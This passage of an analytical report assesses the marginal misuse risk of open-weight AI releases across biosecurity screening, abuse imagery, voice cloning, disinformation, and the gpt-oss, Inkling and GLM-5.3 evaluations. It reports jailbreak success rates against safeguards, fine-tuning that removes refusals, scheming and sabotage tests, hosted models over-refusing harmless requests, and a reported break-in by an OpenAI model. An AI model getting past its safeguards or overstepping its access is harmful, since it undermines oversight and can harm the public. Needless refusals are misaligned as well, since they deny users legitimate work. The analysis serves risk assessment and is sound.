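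Protection also depends on how reliably the suppliers that screen recognise dangerous orders. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those recognised a dangerous order, an order placed with a random supplier would fail 72 per cent of the time. IFP argues that the protection would be greater than this, because an attacker who can't tell which suppliers screen may be deterred from ordering. It compares this deterrent effect to that of LoJack, a hidden radio tracker for cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where LoJack was introduced, although fewer than 2 per cent of cars had it.

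The comparison with LoJack is weaker than it looks, because a car thief's risk builds up with each theft. If 2 per cent of cars have trackers, a thief who steals 50 cars a year has a 64 per cent chance of taking at least one that police can trace. Someone who places a single DNA order takes the risk only once. In the model, very low coverage is close to worthless, whereas with LoJack it was valuable. Deterrence may well matter, but there are no attempted attacks from which to measure how much.

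### What the tests of screening measured

Published and unpublished tests of screening have examined the software, the suppliers that use it and the staff who check customers. A result for one of these doesn't show how well the others work.

In the best-known test of screening software, published in Science in 2025, a team led by Microsoft researchers checked whether the software could still recognise dangerous proteins after AI design tools had altered them. It could not do so reliably, but detection improved after its makers updated it. IFP notes that when researchers made a few harmless proteins that AI had altered in a similar way, these did not reliably keep their biological function. Some of the sequences that the software missed might therefore have been useless to an attacker. This evidence concerns design tools from around 2023, and IFP would not count on later tools having the same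 limitation.

*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports on a follow-up test of four updated tools under harder conditions. Two of the four detected the altered sequences robustly without further changes and exceeded the US framework's standard. Upgraded versions of the other two also improved. These results are encouraging, but Horvitz still calls for new approaches to screening because the AI tools keep changing. Two of four is a count of software products, so it does not mean that screening stops half of dangerous orders. A supplier may use a different tool, an old version, or no tool at all.

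A miss in such a test means that a program failed to flag a digital sequence. If it missed a real order, the supplier might still refuse the customer. If the order went through, the buyer would have some DNA but would still have to do most of the work of making a weapon. But defenders would lose a report that might have led the police to the buyer, as well as the chance to refuse the order.

Tests of suppliers are more realistic, because the testers place actual orders. A 2025 study suggested that many suppliers had shipped potentially dangerous sequences without adequate screening. IFP says that the study's method was hotly debated, but that several unpublished studies support the general finding. Shipping an order may have been the right decision if the customer was a genuine researcher with a good reason to place it, but it was a failure if the supplier never checked, even if the buyer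 happened to be harmless.

A study cited by IFP found that AI assistance cut the cost of checking a customer from $14.04 to $1.18 while matching or exceeding the accuracy of human reviewers. On a $70 order, the cheapest in IFP's typical range, the cost falls from 20 per cent of the price to under 2 per cent. The saving could persuade smaller suppliers to start checking customers. However, the study doesn't show how many malicious customers either method would catch, since an experienced impostor might fool both.

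Some of these results may also become outdated quickly. Sentinel Bio has long championed screening, but in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write for the organisation that AI agents may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further updates. They still expect screening to work, but accept that it could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it lower priority.

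### Why fraud is easier to measure

British banks could calculate a success rate for unauthorised fraud because they had many fraudulent payments to count, both blocked and missed. For biological weapons, the numbers of blocked and missed attempts are each close to zero or unknown.

An absence of attacks may mean that screening stopped or deterred people, that the laboratory work was too hard for them, or that hardly anyone tried. It also does not rule out a substantial risk. If attacks happened at random at an average rate of one every seven years, there would still be about a 6 per cent chance of seeing none in 20 years. This calculation assumes a constant rate, which a more capable model might change.

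A flagged order also doesn't confirm an attempt at misuse, since most people who order a worrying sequence presumably have a legitimate reason, such as vaccine research. A supplier that flags 100 orders and clears 99 after a check learns something about its false alarms, but it may not have received any orders from attackers.

Researchers also withhold the most useful results. IFP mentions three supplier studies that were left unpublished to avoid exposing weaknesses. It also opposes public lists of suppliers that screen, because they would show attackers which suppliers to avoid. These reasons are sound, but the secrecy means that outside analysts have to trust summaries from people who have seen the evidence, without being able to check that they are fair. An AI developer is in the same position unless a government or an industry body shares the results in confidence.

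Finally, nobody has tested the layers together. Several weak layers may add up to a strong defence, as in the ransomware example. If three layers each stopped 90 per cent of attempts and failed independently, only one attempt in 1,000 would get through. But a skilled, patient attacker who could get past each layer half the time would, on the same assumption, get through one time in eight. A real trial of the whole chain would mean releasing a pathogen, so it cannot be done. COVID-19 tested surveillance, hospitals and vaccines under real conditions, but it provides no evidence about earlier layers, such as checks by DNA suppliers, because nobody had to get past them to start the pandemic.

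### Whether information is the barrier

Experts disagree about what this implies for AI models. Some argue that information is not the main obstacle, because much of the relevant biology is already public, as Kapoor and colleagues pointed out, and an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. On this view, society should focus on defences at the physical stages and on outbreak response, which work whether or not the attacker used AI. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, whom 王 cites, considers DNA screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wants more spending on vaccines and hospital readiness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

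A trial with 153 novices supports this view. Mid-2025 language models gave them no substantial help with the full set of laboratory tasks. IFP, whose authors' employer helped pay for the trial, predicts that this will be the last such finding, because the models did help with most of the individual tasks and have improved since.

The opposing view is that weak screening makes a model's abilities matter more. A model that can explain what to do with materials makes little difference if they are hard to get, but when they are easy to get, the main obstacle becomes a lack of skill, which a capable model might supply. IFP fears a period in which many people can make biological weapons and society has not yet built defences to match.

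AI developers have acted on similar fears. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. By October 2026, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, developers (in their reports) and government AI institutes treated a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern. Neither fact shows that such an attack is likely, and the companies' tests did not establish that the models would give novices meaningful help.

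Anyone who argues that downstream defences make a model safe to release is relying on success rates that nobody has published, and those rates greatly affect the model's marginal risk. Suppose that a new model enables ten more people to reach the point of ordering DNA for an attack. If screening stops 90 per cent of them, one gets through, but if it stops 50 per cent, five do. The marginal risk of the same model at this stage is therefore five times as high in the second case.

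The two sides agree more about policy than about risk. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) records that in June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, alongside Nobel laureates, security experts and leaders of American DNA manufacturers. AI companies have an interest in a defence that other companies would have to operate. The DNA manufacturers' signatures are more persuasive because they would bear the cost, although those that already screen would also gain from a rule that bound their cheaper competitors. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) calls for at least as much attention to AI's defensive uses. These could include better screening software, and AI-assisted customer checks are already cheap enough for small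 suppliers.

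## Measuring defences against abusive imagery, cloned voices and disinformation

Analysts have almost no cases of biological misuse to count, but they have a great deal of data on sexual images of children. In 2025, companies and members of the public sent 21.3 million reports to the tip line of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a US non-profit. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the companies attached 61.8 million images, videos and other files. These figures cover only what somebody noticed, so they don't give a success rate for defences.

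Platforms, phone companies, banks and courts run most of the defences against abusive images, cloned voices and disinformation. They have less time to stop some harms than others. A fake nude picture harms a teenager as soon as a few classmates see it, and a cloned voice has to fool only one listener. Propaganda usually needs a large audience, which gives platforms more chances to stop it.

### How image matching works

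The main defence against known abuse images is hash matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Once analysts confirm that an image shows child sexual abuse, they add its hash to a shared list. A platform can then check the hash of every upload against the list without needing copies of the listed images.

The simplest hashes change completely if somebody alters a single pixel. Many companies therefore use perceptual hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which are based on a picture's visual pattern. A resized copy gets nearly the same hash as the original, and the software reports a match if the difference between the two hashes is below a chosen threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies but also flags more innocent pictures.

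Matching suits older material because offenders share the same files for years. Images of one child have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to NCMEC over two decades. Companies reported 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. Nearly three-quarters of the videos they reported were repeats.

Hash matching can stop later copies of an AI-generated image but not the first one, because a new image isn't on any list until somebody finds it and its hash is added. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before they share its hash. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, adds realistic AI images to its list just as it adds photographs, according to its *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

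Suppose offenders post one photograph 100 times and its hash reaches the list after the fifth post. Matching then stops 95 per cent of the posts. If they instead post 100 different generated images once each, matching stops none of them, even though the software has not changed.

Platforms can also use classifiers to estimate whether an unfamiliar image shows abuse. Classifiers miss some abusive images and flag some harmless ones, so people still have to check many of the results.

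Coverage is another weakness. At the end of 2025, 78 companies voluntarily used NCMEC's list of 12.1 million hashes. That is about 4 per cent of the 2,000 or more companies registered to send NCMEC reports. The share of uploads checked is probably much higher, since five companies sent over 75 per cent of company reports. But as with DNA suppliers, an offender can pick a company that doesn't check uploads.

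Before a hosted image generator alters a file that a user uploads, it can also check the file against the hash list. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* counts more than 30,000 reports in 2025 about users who uploaded a file and typed instructions to try to make abuse material. Another 145,000 reports were about users who uploaded an abuse file to an AI tool without any text. When someone runs an open model at home, no service checks the files or reports them to NCMEC.

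### Counting AI-generated abuse material

The early baseline comes from 2023, when Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, from Stanford and the child-safety organisation Thorn, found that AI-generated images made up under 1 per cent of the abuse imagery on forums. In 2025, the IWF found that 4,586 of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded were AI-generated, or 1 per cent.

The Stanford and Thorn researchers sampled offenders' forums, while the IWF counts what the public reports and what its own analysts find, so comparing their findings does not show that little changed. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report 2025* (2026) warns that its findings do not measure global prevalence.

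The change in video is much clearer. The IWF found 3,443 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, about 5 per cent of all the abuse videos it confirmed. HEJNU's *AI accelerates online child sexual exploitation as global reports surge* gives the increase as 26,385 per cent, which implies there were only 13 in 2024.

The number of AI-generated abuse images then rose sharply too. *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that the IWF found 6,310 in those six months, 40 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the 2025 total as 4,512, slightly below the annual report's figure. With either total, the monthly average nearly tripled. If the IWF recorded abuse images of all kinds at the same pace as in 2025, AI-generated images would now make up a little under 3 per cent of them.

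The true share could be higher, because the IWF can only count the AI images it recognises. Euronews' *Infinite violations* (2026) explains that IWF analysts label an image as AI-generated if it contains obvious mistakes, if the victim says it is AI, or if the creator has left information about how they made it. Analysts also used to look for an overly polished appearance, but many newer images are grainy and badly lit, like ordinary photographs. As generators improve, more of their output may be counted as real photographs.

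Changes in reporting can also distort the totals. INHOPE, an international network of hotlines that includes the IWF, processed nearly 4.8 million reports of suspected abuse material in 2025, 450 per cent more than the year before. The IWF's own confirmed reports rose by 7 per cent over the same period. A change in the amount of underlying abuse is unlikely to explain both increases.

The most misleading figure is NCMEC's count of reports linked to generative AI, which rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports, and they contained nothing that police could act on. Pfefferkorn explains in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that the first 380,000 of these came from Amazon scanning its training data and finding matches with known abuse images. Amazon said none of the material was AI-generated.

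The reporting form had a single box for "Generative AI", and companies ticked it for different reasons. Amazon had also set a loose matching threshold, which produced many false positives. For about six months, news reports and a press release for a Senate bill treated the total as evidence of a flood of AI-generated images.

Excluding Amazon's reports, NCMEC counts more than 182,000 reports about offenders who had, made or tried to make AI abuse material. Most of these concern the uploads described above. Only about 7,000 concerned users who were generating such material or already had it. Another 133,000 mentioned AI but didn't include enough information to show how it was involved. A risk assessment could truthfully cite 1.5 million reports or 7,000, depending on which reports count as AI-related.

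Companies are also poor at labelling AI material when they report it. NCMEC's staff classified more than 158,000 reported files as AI-generated between 2023 and 2025, while the companies flagged just over 11,000. That ratio, about 7 per cent, may understate how much AI material companies can detect, since some may not have tried to label it. NCMEC's analysts have to do most of the sorting, which matters because police need to know whether a picture shows a real child who may be in danger.

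### What open models have added

The IWF's analysts report that several open-source video models came out in 2025 and immediately became popular with offenders. Together with the jump from 13 videos to 3,443, this is strong evidence that open models have added to the harm. The evidence would be stronger if the IWF could say how many videos each model produced.

The jump also affects the choice of baseline. Offenders already had open image generators, but the first good open video model gives them a new capability, so its developer can't use the history of still images to argue that the model will add little to what offenders can do.

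Hosted models have caused similar harm. Around the start of 2026, users got Grok, xAI's model, to undress real people in pictures, including children. Mike Masnick of Techdirt reports that police have since arrested several people for making abuse material with Grok, in some cases after the social network X reported them to NCMEC. Hosting did not prevent the abuse, but it left records that an open model would not have, and these helped police find some of the people responsible.

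Much less is known about abusive images of adults. An analyst can often recognise an illegal picture of a child by sight, but cannot tell from a picture of an adult whether the person agreed to its publication. Matching services such as StopNCII therefore depend on victims, who first have to discover the image.

Children's own reports have the same limitation. Report Remove, a British service, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 from children who believed somebody had faked a sexual image of them, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* cautions that some of these images may have been made with ordinary editing software. The figures also leave out every child who didn't know about the image or was too ashamed to report it.

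### Removal times and the Take It Down Act

Once somebody has found an abusive image, the obvious measure is how long it stays online. NCMEC sent companies more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and the images took an average of 2.6 days to come down. That average can include only images that companies eventually removed, and NCMEC publishes a separate list of notices that did not lead to removal.

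In the United States, the Take It Down Act covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown, including AI-generated ones. Since May 19, 2026, it has required platforms that carry users' content to let people request removal. Platforms must take down the image and any known identical copies within 48 hours of a valid request, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026), which enforces this part of the law. The law firm Orrick's guide *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026) puts the civil penalty at $53,088 per violation. People who post the images can also face criminal charges.

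NCMEC's average of 2.6 days is about 62 hours, so a platform working at that pace would miss the limit. The comparison is rough because NCMEC's notices concern children and go to companies in many countries.

There is little evidence yet of how well platforms comply. The FTC sent warning letters to a dozen websites in May, and Inside Privacy's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act's Notice and Removal Requirements Enter Into Effect* reports that the agency intends to enforce the law "vigorously". In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked people to report platforms that missed the deadline. Complaints will help the FTC find offenders, but they won't show how many requests platforms handled properly.

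Platforms could supply that figure. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests giving every removal request a number so that victims can follow its progress. A platform that did this could easily calculate the share of valid requests it had met within 48 hours. That share would be a true success rate, though only for removal after a request.

Even a platform that always met the 48-hour deadline would leave victims exposed for a time, because the 48 hours start when the victim makes a valid request, and by then other people may have saved the image. The duty to remove copies covers only identical ones, so a victim would probably need to make a new request for each newly generated picture. The threat of a large fine could also lead platforms to remove lawful images, which would count as successes in a simple removal rate.

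The UK has also targeted the tools by making it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to generate child abuse material, with penalties of up to five years in prison. This could deter people from sharing versions of open models modified for that purpose. However, the IWF notes that no UK law requires developers to test general-purpose image models before publishing them. In the EU, AI-generated abuse material is still legal in some member states, but a proposed directive would change that.

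Minnesota has banned "nudification" technology, and xAI sued to block the ban in July 2026. Masnick has little sympathy for xAI, but argues in Techdirt that the law is far too broad and probably unconstitutional. A developer who lists the ban as an existing defence should say that a court may strike it down.

### Cloned voices

A voice-cloning program copies a person's voice from a recording. A criminal can then use the cloned voice to phone that person's relative, pretend to be the person in trouble and ask for money. The first possible defence is a consent check, such as requiring the speaker to read out a particular statement before the service copies their voice.

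Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, examined six voice-cloning products in March 2025. Four had no meaningful technical check for the speaker's consent, and customers only had to declare that they had the right to use the voice. The review did not measure what share of fraudulent clones such checks prevent. Consent checks also don't prevent misuse of open voice models, because the person running the program can skip them.

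Phone companies provide another defence. In the United States, they attach a digital signature to many calls to vouch for the caller's right to use the number displayed. This makes numbers harder to fake, but the signature doesn't verify the caller's voice.

The system can also fail at its own task. In January 2024, thousands of people in New Hampshire received automated calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, had given them the system's highest level of assurance, and later paid $1 million to settle the case with the Federal Communications Commission. The commission ruled that the existing limits on automated calls apply to AI voices. The clone reportedly came from a hosted service, ElevenLabs, so the incident is poor evidence about open models.

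Banks have the last chance to stop the payment. If a bank holds an unusual payment for a day, the customer has time to phone the real relative, and this works equally well against a cloned voice and a human impersonator. Since October 2024, British banks have had to reimburse most victims of authorised payment fraud, up to £85,000 per claim, which gives them a strong reason to question suspicious payments.

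No usable success rate exists for any of these defences against cloned voices. UK Finance's fraud totals don't show which scams used a clone, victims often can't tell, and few people record their calls. To estimate how much fraud a new open voice model would add, an analyst would have to guess how many scams already use cloning and how many more people a better clone would fool.

### Disinformation and its audience

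Propagandists used to need people to write their posts. A language model can now write thousands for almost nothing, but the posts have no effect unless people read them. Suppose an operation runs 200 fake accounts, each with 30 real followers. If nobody follows more than one account, its posts can reach 6,000 people directly. Writing ten times as many posts gives the same 6,000 people more to read, and may annoy them. To reach anyone else, the operation needs new followers, people who share its posts, or a platform that recommends them.

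Making disinformation cheaper to produce may not give it more influence, because the main constraint is finding an audience. Platforms make that harder when they remove fake accounts.

A reasonable objection to this argument is that publishing more posts raises the chance that at least one spreads widely. If each post had a one in 100,000 chance of doing so, an operation that published 1,000 posts would have about a 1 per cent chance of at least one success. With 100,000 posts, the chance would be 63 per cent. But this assumes that the extra posts are just as good and that the platform doesn't notice the accounts publishing them. AI agents could also weaken the bottleneck if they learned to build convincing accounts and win followers without human help.

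OpenAI's October 2026 account of two campaigns mostly supports the idea of a bottleneck. The Record reported the details in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The Russian operators set up a front research centre in Latin America, staffed by locals who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. They used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

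The Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators also used AI to write social media comments, which were the easiest material to produce but drew little attention and seem to have achieved the least. In both cases, the more successful material reached readers through people or publications they might trust.

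OpenAI could ban these accounts because the operators were using its hosted model. If they had downloaded an open-weight model instead, a social network might still have found their fake accounts, but no AI company would have seen the documents being written. OpenAI's report also covers only the operations it caught, and takedown counts from social networks have the same limitation. Meta said it removed around 20 covert influence operations in 2024, but nobody knows how many it missed.

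Meta also published one of the few figures on AI's share of misinformation. During major elections in 2024, AI content made up less than 1 per cent of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated. This suggests that AI content was a small share of misinformation at the time, but fact-checkers see only a small part of what people post, and models have improved a great deal since. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, so it can't easily repeat the measurement there.

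The maker of an AI video generator can attach a hidden record of where a video came from, but a platform has to keep that record and show it to viewers. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with such a record to eight platforms. Only YouTube disclosed that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where many viewers would miss it. A single video can't establish a failure rate, but this should have been an easy case. People who use open models can leave the record out.

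### Where the addition is largest

Of these three harms, abusive imagery is the one open models have most clearly worsened. Offenders adopted the models quickly, and the images can do harm before any platform can act. Matching and removal still limit how far an image spreads, which would help a victim whose image might otherwise circulate for 20 years, but they are much less useful to a student whose classmates made the image that morning.

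For cloned voices, the best-documented failures either involve hosted services or come from reports that don't identify the type of model. A developer can reasonably count banks' payment checks as a defence, since they don't depend on recognising a cloned voice, but there is no published figure for how often they work.

The evidence that open models add harm is weaker still for disinformation, and the need to reach an audience gives society some natural protection. That protection is easy to overestimate because the published counts omit any operation that uses an open model and escapes platforms' notice, however many people it persuades.

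## Estimating what the new weights add

After choosing a baseline and describing the defences, an assessor has to estimate what the new weights would add. They can watch people attempt a task with and without a model, compare the model's test scores with those of other models, or compare publishing the weights with hosting them. Developers have mostly compared scores, which is the quickest option but the furthest from actual misuse.

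### Trials with people

In an uplift trial, researchers give some volunteers a model, give the rest only the web, and compare how well the two groups do. The best-known early trials tested planning on paper. In January 2024, RAND researchers found no statistically significant difference between the biological attack plans of teams with a language model and those of teams with only the internet. The same month, OpenAI published a test of GPT-4 with 100 biologists and students, and found at most a mild improvement that was not statistically significant either. Both results were reassuring at the time, but the models tested are now badly out of date.

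*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of 153 novices in a real laboratory. Biosecurity experts cite this trial when they argue that information is not the main barrier. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers, mostly undergraduates, worked on five tasks that together stood in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the web and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the web alone.

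Only four people with models (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

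So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Even if ten people with models had completed the core tasks, twice as many as in the other group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The people with models also tended to get further before they failed. At 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the group with models had succeeded. With more time, some of those people might have finished.

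Models from the same period helped far more with biology tasks done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight sets of biology tests, allowing up to 13 hours for some. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the web, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had the internet but no AI on three of the four tests where that comparison was possible.

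A ratio like this can exaggerate the practical effect. A person whose accuracy rises from 5 to 20 per cent is four times as accurate but still wrong four times out of five. The sample was also small and unusual. Ten people without a science background did most of the written tests, and some participants had experience evaluating or prompting models, which many novices would not have.

The two trials are compatible because one mostly tested whether people could find the right answer and the other whether they could carry out the work. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so a model's own score is a poor guide to how much a novice will gain from it, at least for now. Novices may get better results from the same models as they learn to use them.

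Both trials used the web as their baseline, and neither had a group using the best weights already public. A trial that compared a new model with those weights would have to be very large. Suppose 57 per cent of novices succeed at a task with the best public weights and 60 per cent succeed with the new model. Researchers would need about 4,200 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of significance. Hong and colleagues had fewer than 80 in each group and published their results six months after the laboratory work ended.

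Uplift trials are therefore better at showing that models have become dangerous than at measuring a small addition. In the threat actor taxonomy discussed earlier, Zhang adds that the trials' results depend heavily on who takes part, how long they have and which tasks they get. People who use the results often don't know where the assumptions behind them stop holding. Zhang also cites David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

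### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

Comparing models with each other is much faster. The most detailed published example for an open-weight release is OpenAI's August 2025 study of gpt-oss, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) begin by noting that developers had estimated harm by reporting how often their models refused unsafe requests, which describes the model as released, although attackers can change it.

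OpenAI therefore ran a worst-case fine-tuning test. It trained copies of the larger gpt-oss model to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have built a comparable model from scratch. It then compared these copies with its hosted model o3 and the open models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

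| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, four tests run by OpenAI | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, but often by little |
| Biology, four tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Cybersecurity puzzles and simulated networks | Never better | Not compared |

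The extra training raised the biology scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused. It made little difference in cybersecurity, where no model completed a simulated network without hints. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "high" capability level in both fields. In biology, a model at the "high" level would give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI could therefore use a score below o3's to assess absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

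Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. In the 2026 conference version, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues go a little further and describe the "net new harm" from the release as limited.

The study has errors in both directions. OpenAI did not fine-tune the rival models in the same way, so it compared a worst case for gpt-oss with a milder case for the others. This would make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it was, which is the safer mistake. OpenAI also had limited training data and used fairly simple tools, so a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than OpenAI did.

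A later developer could easily make the opposite, less safe mistake. If it tested its own model only as released and compared the score with OpenAI's worst-case score for fine-tuned gpt-oss, its model would look safer than it was.

The cybersecurity tests included no other open models, so OpenAI could not show how much gpt-oss would add to the hacking abilities already available for download. It could show only that gpt-oss was weaker than o3, which was itself well below the threshold. That argument was good enough in August 2025, but it would not work for today's best open models, which perform much better in simulated attacks.

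Wallace and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They also note that they considered only test scores, although one model may be easier to run or adapt than another with the same score. They warn developers to consider absolute risk too, since small increases can add up.

### Thinking Machines' assessment of Inkling

Thinking Machines Lab, a US company led by Mira Murati, released its first open-weight model, Inkling, on July 15, 2026. It explained its reasoning for the release on July 31 in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026). Inkling was not among the most capable models, so the company mainly asked whether the weights would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It decided they probably would not.

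The company based this on three sources of evidence. Its internal tests covered dangerous knowledge and skills in weapons and cyberattacks, a broad set of other misuse, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. Inkling's results were in line with those of other open models. The company also ran a fine-tuning study to find the model's worst-case capabilities, and gave four outside organisations access before release:

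- Scale AI tested general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI tested help with weapons and cyberattacks.
- Apollo Research tested whether the model would scheme or sabotage its users' work.

This is broader than the gpt-oss study, which covered only biology and cybersecurity. The company also called a finding that a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient", so it considered whether Inkling's ability to handle images and audio, its scope for customisation or its accessibility would make harmful capabilities meaningfully easier to use. Wallace and colleagues had left this question open.

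How easily people can use a model can matter as much as its test scores. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026), even the compressed version needs at least 600 GB of graphics memory, far more than a home computer has. That would deter many ordinary users from running their own copy, though other companies also host the model. A smaller model with the same dangerous skills would get the same scores but reach many more people.

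Outsiders can check little of this from the model card. The safety section gives the same overall conclusion but no scores for the weapons or cyberattack tests. The software developer Simon Willison found the card much shorter than he had come to expect from US laboratories (Willison, 2026, *Inkling*).

The safety scores the card does give come from prompt tests of the released model. On one set of adversarial prompts, Inkling scored 78 per cent, the highest of the six open models in the table, while DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 36 per cent. These scores are useful to a company building a chatbot, but a regulator can learn little from them about deliberate misuse because, as Wallace and colleagues pointed out, an attacker can change the model.

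The card's advice on the remaining risks has a similar problem. Inkling sometimes complies with harmful requests phrased indirectly or as role-play, and Thinking Machines recommends defence in depth, with filters around the model to catch these requests. A criminal running a private copy has no reason to install them, though an honest business might well do so.

### Comparing publication with hosting

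When a developer compares publishing the weights with hosting the same model, the difference depends largely on how well the hosted safeguards work.

Suppose criminals send a model 1,000 harmful requests, and a published copy with its safeguards removed answers all of them. If the hosted version stops 95 per cent, it answers 50, and publishing the weights adds 950 answers. If the hosted version stops only 20 per cent, it answers 800, and publishing adds 200. The developer with worse safeguards can therefore report a smaller marginal risk, even though its hosted model answers far more harmful requests.

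The evidence on hosted safeguards is mixed. In the Zhang and Knight trial, 89.6 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting potentially dangerous biological information from the mid-2025 models, despite their safeguards. By contrast, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple attacks all failed against Anthropic's protected Claude models, but got past the safeguards of the open model GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

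These studies measured different things. The trial's participants answered biology test questions, many of which a student might innocently ask, and judged the difficulty for themselves. More than a year later, Fasano and colleagues simulated attackers seeking help with hacking. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.AI and has an obvious interest in the result. Their result of zero applies only to the simple attacks they tried, so it doesn't show that a skilled and patient attacker would fail.

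An assessor has to choose a figure from this range, and the choice can decide the result. In its biology tests, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with a version of o3 that had no refusals, as an upper limit on what attackers could get from the hosted model by bypassing its safeguards. This comparison treats the safeguards as if they stopped nothing. If they worked well, attackers' real alternative was much weaker than that version of o3, and publishing gpt-oss added more than the comparison suggests.

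An open model's own safeguards can't be credited in the same way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) notes that people who host the model themselves can circumvent these safeguards, however robust they were in testing.

The comparison should also count the legitimate requests that good hosted safeguards may block. In Thinking Machines' table, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 96 per cent on the adversarial prompts but only 55 per cent on the harmless set, where Inkling scored 96 per cent. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by an OpenAI model because US frontier models had declined to help.

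### What Z.AI published with GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is a harder case than gpt-oss or Inkling because it clearly advanced the open frontier in one dangerous skill. According to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.AI reported in the model card that the model's cyber capabilities had developed faster than expected, with the greatest gains in the later stages of an attack.

Z.AI's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, up from 77.2 for GLM-5.2 and slightly ahead of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, it scored 54.4, more than double GLM-5.2's 24.4 but behind both closed models. The capability GLM-5.3 adds can therefore look large when it is compared with Z.AI's previous model, or nearly zero when its CyberGym score is compared with those of the closed models.

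The company also spent two weeks evaluating the model's safety with vetted security partners before releasing the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay and the published scores are more than many open-weight developers have offered. But the scores measure what the model can do in a test and are weak evidence of how many real attacks would succeed.

The main outside assessments came after the weights were public, too late to affect the decision to release them. CAISI published its results 20 days after the release. Fasano and colleagues report that CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. In late October, the security research firm Irregular found that the model could complete 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that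 this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though still behind the leading models' results.

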